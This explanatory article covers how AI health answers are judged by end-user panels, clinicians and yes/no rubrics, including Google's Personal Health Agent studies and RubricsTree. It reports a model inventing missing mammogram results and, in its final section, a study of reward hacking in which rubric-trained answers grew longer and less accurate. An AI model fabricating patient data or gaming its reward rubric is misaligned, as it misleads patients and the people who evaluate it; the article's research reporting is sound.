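# Judging the personalisation and trustworthiness of AI health answers with end-user panels and yes/no rubrics

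## What does it mean for people to rate an AI health answer?

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary prose. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, and many people use a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers can evaluate the answers by showing them to people and recording their opinions. When those people resemble the chatbot's intended users, they are called an end-user panel.

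Panel members usually either compare two answers to the same question without knowing which system wrote which, or check an answer against a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer. Researchers call each requirement a criterion. Many rubrics now consist of narrow yes/no questions. Similar scores from different studies can mean quite different things, depending on who rated the answers and what they were shown.

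### How many people ask chatbots about health

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all US adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, put monthly use of chatbots for health at 29% in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. In the UK, King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service.

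Health is also a common subject in conversation logs. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations with researchers. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation that touched on it. These volunteers may not be typical users. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week asking health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

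Most of these people are satisfied. Among the health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. These figures are of limited use to a developer because people who found a chatbot useless may have stopped asking it, and a general question about helpfulness can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one that the same person received a week later. It is also unclear whether users would notice a bad answer. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, and 44% were not.

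### Why exam scores leave the question open

For years the standard test of a medical language model was an exam. MedQA draws its questions from the US medical licensing examination and MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, says such benchmarks provide inexpensive, repeatable evidence about specific capabilities within a bounded scope. That scope is a problem because exam questions differ from the questions people ask chatbots. An exam question typically supplies the relevant facts about the patient and has an agreed answer. Someone asking a chatbot supplies whatever comes to mind and gets back several paragraphs, which could be right in some places and incomplete or poorly suited to the reader in others.

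Writing prose is also a separate skill from picking an option. *LLMEval-Med* (2025), a benchmark built mainly around Chinese medical practice, found that models were good at recalling knowledge but worse at reasoning and generating text, and concluded that fully open-ended medical writing still needed human evaluation. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a better model can be missing facts, because the user may not know to mention the most relevant detail. A model may do very well when given the full clinical scenario and still fail to draw the same details out of a real user. Sayres and colleagues at Google support this point with a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

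The Google team's experiment shows that a health answer can be correct without being very helpful. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, matched 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified health records. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, answered each question three times: without the record, with a short summary of demographics, conditions and medications, and with the full clinical notes. Clinicians then rated a subset of 95 on a scale from −1 to 1 while viewing the whole record. The answers written without the record scored 0.90 for agreement with medical consensus but only 0.13 for overall helpfulness. Adding the short summary raised helpfulness to 0.53, while the consensus score did not change significantly (0.94). An exam measures something close to agreement with consensus, but it doesn't measure helpfulness.

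Exams are still useful. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), a position paper, treats good benchmark performance as necessary but not sufficient for good performance in use. It attributes the gap between the two to unstated assumptions, such as that the outcome a benchmark measures resembles the outcome that matters to patients, and argues that even the best-designed benchmark cannot settle some of them. The same objection applies to panels, because a rating is a stand-in for what happens when somebody acts on the answer.

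### Choosing the raters

Lay raters have no clinical training. Some are patients, and those who live with the condition in question know things about it that healthy volunteers don't. The asker knows best what they wanted to find out, but may be badly placed to judge whether the answer is true. Clinicians can check the medicine, but have to guess what the asker wanted. An autorater is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human. It is cheap enough to run on every question, which is why Sayres and colleagues used one on all 2,257 questions and clinicians on 95.

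These choices change the results. On the same 95, the autorater gave the answers written with full clinical notes a mean helpfulness of 0.95, while the clinicians gave them 0.49. The autorater also scored those answers above the ones written from the short summary, whereas the clinicians' scores for the two did not differ significantly. Both agreed on the main finding, that a model gives more helpful answers with some of the record than with none. But a developer who reported only the autorater's figure would make the answers look much more helpful than the clinicians judged them to be.

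### What raters see and how they reply

In the simplest task, the rater sees a single answer. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The rater can also read a whole conversation, which takes longer but is the only way to judge whether the chatbot asked a sensible follow-up question before giving advice.

Many studies have people rate answers on a Likert scale, an ordered set of options, usually five, such as "not at all" to "very". A rater might score how relevant an answer is to the asker's situation, which means deciding what counts as relevant and how relevant an answer must be to earn a four. A yes/no item, such as whether the answer mentions the blood thinner that the asker takes, leaves the rater much less to decide. It also covers much less, so a rubric needs many such items. Physicians working on HealthBench, a large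 medical benchmark, also rate this way, marking one criterion at a time as met or not met for a given AI response in a conversation.

Raters can also choose which of two answers they prefer, without scoring either on a scale. Researchers then report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. People often find it easier to choose between two texts than to grade one. But a win rate is only relative, so an answer can win even when both are dangerous.

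### Whose health the rater has in mind

A rater may be judging an answer about their own health, about a fictional patient in a short description, about a real stranger whose record they can read, or about nobody in particular. Reports of rating studies can leave this unclear. It matters a great deal for any claim about personalisation, which means fitting an answer to the asker's age, conditions, medicines, data and aims.

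One question in the Google experiment was about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heart rate. Without the user's health record, the model explained the term, went through possible causes and suggested that the user review their medical history. That would be enough for many people, but this record belonged to a woman with persistent tachycardia, weight loss and chronic fatigue. With the record, the model pointed out that her fast heart rate was persistent and might be a clue to her other symptoms. Raters have little reason to mark the generic answer down unless they have read the record. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their answers without records may have scored lower than they would have if the raters had known nothing about the patient. Even raters who saw the records were judging on behalf of a simulated user, because the team matched questions to records by plausibility.

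Personalising an answer does not always improve it. Asked how to treat skin redness, the model considered only explanations it found in the record summary, such as hand dermatitis and lymphedema. A rater who counted references to the patient's history would have scored the answer well, but clinicians flagged it as potentially harmful because it ignored other causes and did not explicitly tell the patient to see a doctor for a diagnosis.

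A chatbot can only use the information it has, and in the Pew survey 26% of health users said they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

### Trust, perceived trustworthiness and trustworthiness

People in this field use "trust" loosely to mean three different things. Trust is a rater's attitude towards a chatbot or AI in general. Perceived trustworthiness is the rater's assessment of how far a particular answer can be relied on. Trustworthiness is how reliable the answer actually is. Reliance is separate from all three. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) follows Lee and See's older distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person can distrust a chatbot and still do what it suggests, perhaps because the surgery is closed.

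Their experiment clearly shows that people's trust in AI for health information can change even when the answers don't. They recruited 500 people online and showed them all the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models, which varied in whether the risks were specific to health and whether the cards explained how they arise. Those who had read the cards reported lower trust in AI for health information, by about 0.45 of a standard deviation. Among people who had not read the cards, those with a weaker understanding of language models trusted them more. Although the cards lowered trust, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, which is arguably what they most need to know.

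A case from the Google experiment shows how all three can differ. A user asked about her mammogram results, but the model had only the short summary of her record, which didn't contain any, so it made some up. If this user is wary of chatbots in general, she might still give the reply five out of five for trustworthiness because it is specific and calmly worded. Her trust would be low and her rating high, even though the answer is worthless. When the model had the full record, it correctly told her that the results were missing. She might well rate that reply lower because it doesn't give her any results, but anyone who checked both replies against the record would rate it higher.

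### Measuring whether raters agree

If two raters score the same answer very differently, their average score is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore report inter-rater reliability, which measures how closely raters agree when they judge the same answers. Three statistics are commonly used to measure it.

Percent agreement is the share of judgements on which the raters gave the same reply. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two raters each say yes to 80% of items at random, without reading them, they will still match on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 for a double yes, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a double no).

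Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the most they could have achieved above chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles more. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative classes. Observed agreement was 0.80, and chance agreement was high, at 0.65, because all three models put most criteria in the normative class. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43, which is conventionally considered moderate.

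The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores such as Likert ratings. It is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from one source, which in a reliability study is normally real differences between the answers. If the scores have a variance of 1.0 and differences between answers account for 0.6 of it, the ICC is 0.6, and the rest comes from raters being strict or lenient and from noise. Researchers can calculate the same share for other sources, so the meaning of a reported ICC depends on which source it covers. Borgohain and Mariathas report an ICC of 2.4% for physicians in HealthBench, which means that the physicians were similar in overall leniency and that their identity explains very little of the variation in the marks. A high value would have been a problem here, because the marks would have depended heavily on which physician gave them.

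## What did the Personal Health Agent panel do and find?

The Personal Health Agent is a Google research prototype that answers health and fitness questions using a person's own data, such as smartwatch readings and blood test results. It combines three smaller agents, which are language models with their own instructions and tools. One analyses data, one answers medical questions and one acts as a coach. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes the prototype as a research framework, not a product. However, Google lists the work among the research behind its Fitbit health coach. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* announced a public preview of that coach for some paying Fitbit users in the US.

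Several groups of people rated the prototype, including a panel of 17 end users who compared the medical question-answering agent with the plain model underneath it. The panel illustrates how much the results of these studies depend on the exact wording of the questions.

### How the team set it up

The team took 50 health questions adapted from a collection of real ones and added personal details. Some questions mentioned the asker's age, sex or ethnicity, and others a long-term condition such as diabetes, heart disease or poor kidney function.

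Two systems answered every question. The base model was Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is now old. The agent was the same model with access to web search, a US government database of medical research, a source of population statistics and a tool for running code. It repeatedly decided what it needed to know, looked it up and examined the result until it had enough to answer. Both systems were asked to give a comprehensive answer that took account of the context and to cite authoritative sources where appropriate. But the base model had no tools, so it had to produce its citations from memory.

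Before showing the answers to anyone, the team converted them to a standard format, put them in random order and hid which system had written each one. The raters were aged 25 to 50. Each seems to have judged all 50 pairs, because the standard errors on the win rates are about what 850 comparisons (17 raters × 50 pairs) would give.

Raters completed six items. Three were yes/no questions applied to each answer separately, in a style the team took from earlier work on precise boolean rubrics. For the other three, raters had to choose answer A or answer B and could not call a tie.

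| Item | What raters had to decide | Agent | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (yes/no) | Whether the answer dealt with the question, or explained why it couldn't | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Groundedness (yes/no) | Whether it was "grounded in the user's personal information" | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Trustworthiness (yes/no) | Whether any statistics were "derived from the cited sources" | 96.9% | 38.7% |
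| Personalisation (A or B) | Which answer was more relevant given the asker's details | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Defining terms (A or B) | Which used "fewer undefined technical or medical jargon" | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Citations (A or B) | Which cited credible, relevant sources "that can be verified" | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Percentages for the yes/no items are the share of yes replies, and the rest are win rates. The two systems were about equal on relevance. The base model had a small but statistically significant lead on groundedness. The agent won all three comparisons, but its lead on defining terms was not statistically significant (p = 0.057) once the analysis allowed for repeated judgements by the same people.

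The raters agreed well with each other. Fleiss' kappa on the yes/no items was 0.684 for the base model's answers and 0.941 for the agent's, and it was 0.668 for the comparisons. Nearly every reply behind the 0.941 was a yes, so a kappa that high means the raters also mostly agreed on the few noes.

### What the trustworthiness item measured

The 58-point gap on trustworthiness is by far the largest difference between the systems. It seems odd that people would rate an answer as relevant and fitted to the asker on the other yes/no items, but not as trustworthy.

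Raters were told to act as fact-checkers, clicking on the sources and looking for the numbers, rather than to say whether they trusted the answer. They were to reply no if the statistic wasn't in the source, the source didn't support the claim, the link was broken or irrelevant, or the answer misquoted the number. "Trustworthy" therefore meant that the answer had citations that checked out. An answer with a correct figure would fail if its link was dead, and one that accurately copied a wrong figure from a real web page could pass, because raters weren't asked to judge the source's quality on this item. The instructions also offered no "not applicable" reply for answers that contained no statistics.

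The search tool is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap. The agent could find real pages, and it was instructed to give their exact addresses and not make up links. Language models that cite from memory often produce addresses that don't exist or attach a number to the wrong page. The published percentage combines dead links and wrong numbers, so it doesn't show which was more common.

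The citations item gives some support for this. Suppose that raters always chose the agent when only its statistics checked out, always chose the base model when only the base model's did, and otherwise chose at random. If the two systems' failures were independent, only the agent would pass in about 59% of pairs, and only the base model in about 1%. Splitting the remaining 39% evenly gives the agent a win rate of 79%, close to the 76.9% it actually got. The citations item probably adds little to what the trustworthiness item already measured.

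The gap in medical knowledge was much smaller. On more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions in cardiology, endocrinology, sleep medicine and fitness, the agent scored 83.6% and the base model 81.8%. None of the panel's six items covered whether the medical advice was correct. That is reasonable for lay raters, but it is easy to forget when reading the results.

The panel found that the agent's statistics could nearly always be traced to the sources it cited, while the base model's usually couldn't. Checking a number against its source is a sensible task for lay raters, and arguably better than asking them how reliable an answer feels. The result is useful, but it doesn't measure perceived trustworthiness, and the researchers described it as if it did. They concluded that users did not perceive the base model's answers as reliable for health decisions, and Xu and Heydari wrote that end users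 found the agent's answers "substantially more personalized and trustworthy".

### Were the answers more personalised?

The two personalisation results point in opposite directions. The base model did slightly better on the yes/no item, and the agent won 71.9% of the comparisons. (The researchers also describe the second result as a 43.8% increase, which is the gap between 71.9% and 28.1%.)

Both results can be right. The asker's details were in the question, so both systems had them, and an answer could earn a yes by acknowledging them and using them somewhere. The instructions gave the example of an answer saying that exercise recommendations might differ at age 65. Both systems scored above 95%, so the item could hardly show that one was better. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater has to decide which answer used the details better, so differences of degree count.

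The citations may also have affected the choice. A rater who had just found a broken link in answer A might prefer answer B on everything that followed. Blinding and format normalisation don't prevent this, because raters can still tell whether a link works. The study can't separate this effect from better personalisation.

A bigger limitation is that the panellists were judging answers based on somebody else's details. A healthy 30-year-old can see that an answer mentions kidney disease, but may not know whether the advice suits a person who has it. The panel also had nobody over 50, the age group in which heart and kidney disease are most common.

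### About 28 seconds an answer

The researchers report that the panel spent 13 hours in total. Seventeen people each judged two answers to each of 50 questions, making 1,700 annotations at an average of about 28 seconds each.

That is very little time. One of the agent's sample answers, about a blood sugar result, has around 170 words and would take most people about 40 seconds to read. These raters also had to answer three yes/no questions, open the links, find the statistics and do their share of the comparisons. If the figure is right, they can't have checked many sources properly, and the trustworthiness result depends entirely on those checks.

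The reported time may be a mistake. If each rater spent thirteen hours, each answer would have taken nearly eight minutes, which is much closer to the ten minutes per conversation that another panel in the same project took. Anyone planning to rely on the 96.9% would want to know whether the reported time is correct.

### Five physicians and the same word

The team also had five physicians compare summaries of health data from 30 real participants in an earlier study. The data covered questionnaires, Fitbit readings and blood tests. The agent and the base model each wrote a summary for every participant, and the physicians judged them without knowing which system had written each one. They spent 77 hours on this, or about 15 minutes per summary.

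The physicians much preferred the agent's summaries. They judged that 96.4% of the agent's summaries highlighted the most clinically significant findings, against 73.8% of the base model's. The agent also did better at connecting different kinds of data (79.4% against 50.0%), summarising comprehensively (96.4% against 64.2%) and giving working, relevant references (77.6% against 42.7%). Physicians rated 65% of its summaries useful or very useful to have before seeing a healthcare provider, against 30% of the base model's. They also rated the potential harm of acting on a summary, and the researchers describe the agent's results as highly favourable.

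But the agent was no more accurate. The physicians judged everything in the summary to be factually correct and consistent with the source data for 72.7% of the agent's summaries and 75.0% of the base model's, which is not a significant difference. The two also did not differ significantly in whether their suggested next steps were clinically justifiable or whether their diagnoses matched the record.

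Despite this, the agent won 82.4% of the comparisons on trustworthiness, which the wording of the question helps explain. Physicians were asked which response they preferred on trustworthiness, but the instructions described this as the one that felt "more personalized to the user" and acknowledged the data. Trustworthiness therefore meant something close to personalisation here, rather than the traceable statistics it referred to in the end-user panel. Neither result shows that the agent's answers were more medically reliable, and the accuracy item suggests that its summaries weren't.

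The agent also had an advantage in its instructions, which were to define every medical term and acronym, connect wearable data with blood tests and end with a list of sources. The physicians' rubric had items on defined terminology, connections between kinds of data and references. The base model's standing instructions were little more than to act as a health expert and think step by step. Some of the agent's lead may therefore come from its longer prompt, which the team could also have given the base model.

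### Coaching, where experts saw a larger advantage

For the coaching agent, the team asked people to judge conversations about their own lives. Thirty-one participants each chose a scenario they could relate to, such as sleeping badly under stress or drinking too much coffee, and discussed it with several chatbots in a blinded 90-minute session. The baseline was the same Gemini model with a short instruction to be a helpful coach. Three coaching experts, also blinded, later read the transcripts.

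On average, the participants scored the coaching agent 3.5 percentage points above the baseline, and the experts scored it 10.2 points above. The participants' average covers eight measures and the experts' covers 18, but this explains little of the difference between the two groups. On the eight measures that both groups used, with slightly different wording, the experts still scored the agent 9.2 points above the baseline.

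Much of the participants' low average comes from one measure. They thought the baseline was much better at helping them set criteria and a timeline for tracking progress (61.3% against 48.7%). Without that measure, the agent's average lead would have been 5.8 points. The experts also preferred the baseline on this measure, but by only 3.6 points.

Participants and experts disagreed about which chatbot best encouraged the user and made them feel more confident. The participants were evenly split, choosing the agent 48.4% of the time, while the experts chose it 69.9% of the time. The participants knew whether they felt more confident, whereas the experts had to guess from a transcript, so this gap is weak evidence that the experts noticed quality that ordinary users missed. The researchers lean towards that explanation, and it is plausible for some coaching techniques.

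The three experts weren't entirely independent of the design either. They came from a group of 11 whom the team had interviewed about what good coaching involves, and the team based the agent's design on those interviews. It is therefore not surprising that the experts judged its coaching to be good.

### The full system

The team's largest study compared three systems: the three agents working together, a single agent that did everything, and a simpler arrangement that ran the three agents in parallel and merged their replies. A Gemini model simulated 50 users, based on real participants' data, and each simulated user talked with each system. Twenty end users with experience of wearable devices and five experts in fitness, nutrition and sport then read all 150 conversations.

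The experts ranked the full system first for quality 80.0% of the time. The end users ranked it first 48.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Xu and Heydari say that both groups ranked it best in the majority of cases, but the end users' figure is just under half. The end users also ranked the two simpler systems about equally, whereas the experts ranked the single agent last two thirds of the time.

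The experts' scores for the full system and the single agent differed most on asking clarifying questions (77.6% against 38.6%) and least on the accuracy of the health information (87.4% against 81.8%). A reader without coaching experience could easily fail to notice that a clarifying question was missing. The team had also told both groups that numeric accuracy was not the focus and that they needn't worry about data details, so neither group's preference is good evidence that the system's numbers were right.

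### The questions the team dropped

The remaining ratings came from ten data scientists, who checked the data agent's plans for analysing a person's records. Their rubric began with 33 items, such as whether a plan used a reasonable timeframe and whether it checked for enough data. The team then dropped seven items that had low agreement or rarely applied, which raised agreement from 78.4% to 80.2%. The team used the shorter rubric to build an autorater, whose scores matched the experts' well (an ICC of 0.838).

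Three of the dropped items were about whether a plan accounted for how the data were distributed before summarising them, for example with an average. The data scientists agreed only 44% of the time on whether a plan should have done so. The team kept similar items about statistical tests, but it later named neglect of data distributions as one of the agent's two main weaknesses.

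## How is a broad rating turned into yes/no questions?

The Personal Health Agent panel's yes/no items followed a method that Google Research had developed for splitting broad ratings into narrow questions. Long before patients could ask a chatbot about their treatment, researchers faced the same problem when they built checklists for telling good patient leaflets from bad ones. Designing two of these checklists, DISCERN and PEMAT, involved most of the same choices as designing a chatbot rubric.

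### Checklists for patient leaflets

DISCERN dates from the late 1990s and is used to judge written information about treatment choices. Anyone can use it, including patients without specialist knowledge. It has 15 questions, eight about whether a publication is reliable and seven about how well it describes treatments, followed by an overall rating. Raters answer each question on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 2 to 4 meaning "partially".

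The hints in the University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire* narrow down what raters should look for. To earn a 5 for making its sources clear, for example, a leaflet must reference its main claims and give readers a way to check them, such as a bibliography. But the University of Oxford's *Instructions* leave the choice between 2, 3 and 4 to the rater's view of how much the shortcomings matter, so two people could find the same faults in a leaflet and give it a 2 and a 4.

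In the final round of testing, 13 members of self-help groups and 15 information providers rated leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. *DISCERN* (1999) reports agreement on the overall rating as a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.23 among the self-help group members and 0.40 among the information providers. The experts who had helped to develop the questionnaire reached 0.53. The developers wanted patients to be able to use DISCERN, but the self-help group members, who were the closest to ordinary patients, agreed with each other least.

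The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) offers the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, or PEMAT, which is mainly for professionals. The version for printed materials has 17 items on whether people can understand the material and seven on whether they can tell what to do next. Raters mark each item "agree" or "disagree". PEMAT's developers started with a four-point scale and abandoned it after a first round in which raters agreed poorly. (They dropped Spanish-language materials at the same time, so the simpler scale may not deserve all the credit for the later improvement.)

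Even a two-point scale needs a rule for partial cases. AHRQ tells raters to choose "agree" only if the material has the characteristic 80% to 100% of the time. Some items also have a "not applicable" option, for example when a leaflet has no tables to judge, and the score leaves those items out. A leaflet rated "agree" on 12 items, "disagree" on three and "not applicable" on one scores 12 out of 15, or 80%.

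Neither checklist tests whether the information is true. The University of Oxford's *DISCERN* page explains that this would require checking against other sources, and AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* warns that a very understandable leaflet can contain inaccurate information. AHRQ tells PEMAT raters not to use prior knowledge of the subject, and the form has no place to record an error they happen to recognise, such as a wrong dose.

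### Splitting a Likert question

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot may use each person's health data to write them a different answer. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google Research built rubrics for such answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity.

The researchers began with criteria that had complicated reply options, such as a Likert scale or a free-text box. Over several rounds, they rewrote these as a larger number of yes/no questions, which they call a precise boolean rubric. For instance, a designer might replace "How well does the answer use the person's health data?" with separate questions about whether the answer mentions their blood pressure, their cholesterol, their resting heart rate and so on.

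With yes/no questions, two raters who would have taken off different amounts for a missing blood pressure reading both mark it as missing. The rubric's designer, rather than each rater, decides how much the omission matters, and does so once, for all answers. Choosing a plain average as the score gives every item equal weight.

Narrow questions are also more useful to a developer, who can see what to fix from a list of failed items but not from an average personalisation score of 3.4 out of 5.

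The precise boolean rubric had far more criteria than the Likert version, and Metwally and McDuff describe completing it by hand as prohibitively resource-intensive. An autorater can easily work through a long list, but the team also wanted people to be able to use the rubric, partly to check the autorater against human ratings.

### Dropping the questions that don't apply

Most health questions are about one or two things. A rubric for metabolic health might have several criteria on sleep, which are no use to a rater when someone asks what their cholesterol result means. The team therefore kept only the criteria relevant to each case. The resulting adaptive rubric automatically leaves out irrelevant criteria, which PEMAT raters mark "not applicable" by hand.

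Three medical experts judged whether each criterion was relevant, given the user's query and the chatbot's answer, and the majority decided. The team then gave the same task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, without showing it any examples. The model agreed with the experts' majority decision 77% of the time, and its F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines precision (the share of the criteria it kept that were relevant) with recall (the share of the relevant criteria that it kept).

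If both figures describe the same set of decisions, the model rightly kept about 56% of the criteria, rightly dropped about 21% and got the remaining 23% wrong. The figures don't show whether it more often kept irrelevant criteria or dropped relevant ones. Keeping an irrelevant criterion wastes some of the rater's time, but if a relevant one is dropped, nobody checks it and the answer can't lose marks for failing it.

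Another risk of showing the model the chatbot's answer as well as the query is that the model may treat a criterion as irrelevant because the answer doesn't address it. For example, if an answer about painkillers doesn't mention the user's kidney disease, the model might drop the criterion meant to catch that omission. Two answers to the same query could also end up with different lists of criteria, which would make their scores hard to compare.

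Metwally and McDuff found that these mistakes had little effect on the results overall. Raters agreed about as well when the model chose the criteria as when the experts did, and average scores followed a similar pattern. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough. That is reasonable for comparing averages across many answers, but less so for judging a single answer, where the missing criterion may be the important one.

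### What the narrower questions gained

Raters agreed more closely with precise boolean rubrics than with Likert scales, and the difference in ICC was statistically significant. Part of the difference may be a statistical effect of having more items. The adaptive version kept the high agreement and took less than half as long as the full list, which also made it faster than the Likert scales. Both experts and non-experts saved time.

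*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found something similar in simulated consultations. When two patient actors played the same case, rubrics with narrow, case-specific items ranked the doctors and AI systems fairly consistently. Several broader ratings, such as how clearly the clinician explained things, were much less reliable.

The Google team also tested whether the rubrics could be used to distinguish better answers from worse ones. They added increasing amounts of health data to the users' queries, assuming this would lead to better answers. Average boolean scores rose clearly with the amount of data, while average Likert scores barely changed, especially those given by an autorater.

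The team then tested whether each kind of rubric could detect missing data. They chose 141 people with confirmed metabolic conditions, such as diabetes or high cholesterol, from a Google study of about 1,500 volunteers. A language model answered health queries for each person using two versions of the prompt. The first contained all of the person's data. The second left out the key biomarkers for their condition and included an instruction not to use personal health data. An autorater scored both answers with each kind of rubric, and the team subtracted the second answer's score from the first's. The difference was consistently large and positive with the boolean rubric, but smaller and inconsistent with the Likert scale, which often failed to detect the missing data.

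This is good evidence that the boolean rubric is sensitive to missing personal data, but the test was an easy one, because a model instructed to ignore someone's data will fail almost any criterion about whether the answer uses that data. The test didn't include the separate task of spotting an answer that quotes the right cholesterol result but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The team also assumed that the altered answers were worse, which is plausible, but didn't show that their advice was worse. An autorater did all the scoring, so the result is weak evidence of what a lay panel would notice.

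A later Google Research paper states these limits more bluntly, even though Metwally and McDuff are among its authors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say the earlier method can only check how well answers cover the user's data, and does not apply to the open-ended questions people really ask.

### RubricsTree

In June 2026, they released an alternative called RubricsTree, which arranges more than 100 yes/no criteria in a tree. The main branches are broad capabilities, such as medical skills and memory of the user's health information. These divide into narrower areas, and the criteria are the leaves. A lead physician and eight health researchers and engineers built the tree over several rounds, using about 4,000 real queries from users of a personal health agent to find what was missing.

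For each query, a language model starts at the root and follows only the relevant branches, so it doesn't have to check every criterion separately. This takes 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 64.2 seconds for checking each criterion in turn, and is slightly more accurate (80.6% against 76.1%). The model's input includes the query and the user's context but not the answer, so two answers to the same query should be judged by the same criteria. This avoids the problem with the earlier filter.

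When experts chose the relevant criteria from scratch, the model had found only 69% of the ones they picked. The figure rose to 90% when Zhang and colleagues showed experts the model's choices and asked for corrections. The lower figure is probably fairer, because people who review a draft tend to leave it alone unless something is obviously wrong, but the researchers take the higher one as confirmation that the method works at scale. They acknowledge that the tree may sometimes fail to apply rare criteria that are critical for safety.

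#### How the weights work

RubricsTree doesn't count every criterion equally. The root has a weight of 1, which it divides equally among its branches. Each branch divides its share equally among the branches below it, and so on down to the criteria. The weight of a criterion is therefore

W = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/n_K

where n₁ is the number of branches at the root, n₂ is the number at the next level along the path to the criterion, and so on for all K levels. An answer's score is the total weight of the relevant criteria it passes, divided by the total weight of all the relevant criteria.

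In a small made-up tree, the root has two branches, and one of them, medical skills, divides into safety and communication. Safety has two criteria and communication has five. Each safety criterion then has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, and each communication criterion has 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.05.

Suppose one safety criterion and two communication criteria are relevant to a query, which gives a total weight of 0.225. An answer that passes only the safety criterion scores 0.125 / 0.225, or 56%. An answer that passes both communication criteria but fails the safety one scores 0.10 / 0.225, or 44%. This ranking seems about right, since most people would rather have a safe answer than a clear one.

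But this result depends on safety having few criteria. If the experts thought harder about safety and added eight more criteria, each safety criterion would have a weight of 0.025. With the same three criteria relevant, the clear but unsafe answer would now score 0.10 / 0.125, or 80%. Zhang and colleagues chose equal division to avoid the bias of setting weights by hand, but the resulting weights depend on how finely the experts happened to divide each area, which has no necessary connection with how much harm a failure could do.

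#### Agreement with experts

The team compared the scores of six human experts with those from RubricsTree and from an older Google method in which a language model judges answers against general principles.

| | RubricsTree | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| ICC with experts | 0.876 | 0.291 |
| Kappa, all queries | 0.787 | 0.431 |
| Kappa, health data | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Kappa, action plans | 0.806 | 0.364 |
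| Kappa, symptoms | 0.724 | 0.540 |
| Kappa, medical explanations | 0.657 | 0.304 |

These are large improvements. Agreement was perfect for queries about the user's own data, where a rater can often check the answer against a record, and lowest for medical explanations, which leave more room for opinion.

Only one of the six experts was a physician. The researchers describe this panel as "mostly disjoint" from the people who built the tree, but they describe the physician in both groups the same way. If this was the same person, the panel's only physician was checking a rubric they had led the work on. The researchers say a larger round with more physicians is under way.

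RubricsTree was also good at detecting certain planted problems. When the team replaced users' real health data with plausible but false values, RubricsTree gave the resulting answers lower scores at least 97% of the time in every category of query, compared with 48% to 58% for the older method. When the team removed important care instructions from the prompt, such as safety guidance, RubricsTree lowered the score only 63% to 76% of the time.

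### Training a model on the rubric

Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and is adjusted to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues used RubricsTree scores to train three small Qwen models this way. The models' scores on part of the medical benchmark HealthBench rose by 67%, 55% and 40%, with the smallest model gaining the most.

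HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, so this shows that training on one set of criteria can improve performance on another. It is less clear whether the answers also improved in ways that neither rubric covers, and one study gives some reason to doubt it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on a different collection of medical rubrics and had three leading language models compare its answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

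After training, the model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric scored them 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are partly responsible. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. A model can therefore score well by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

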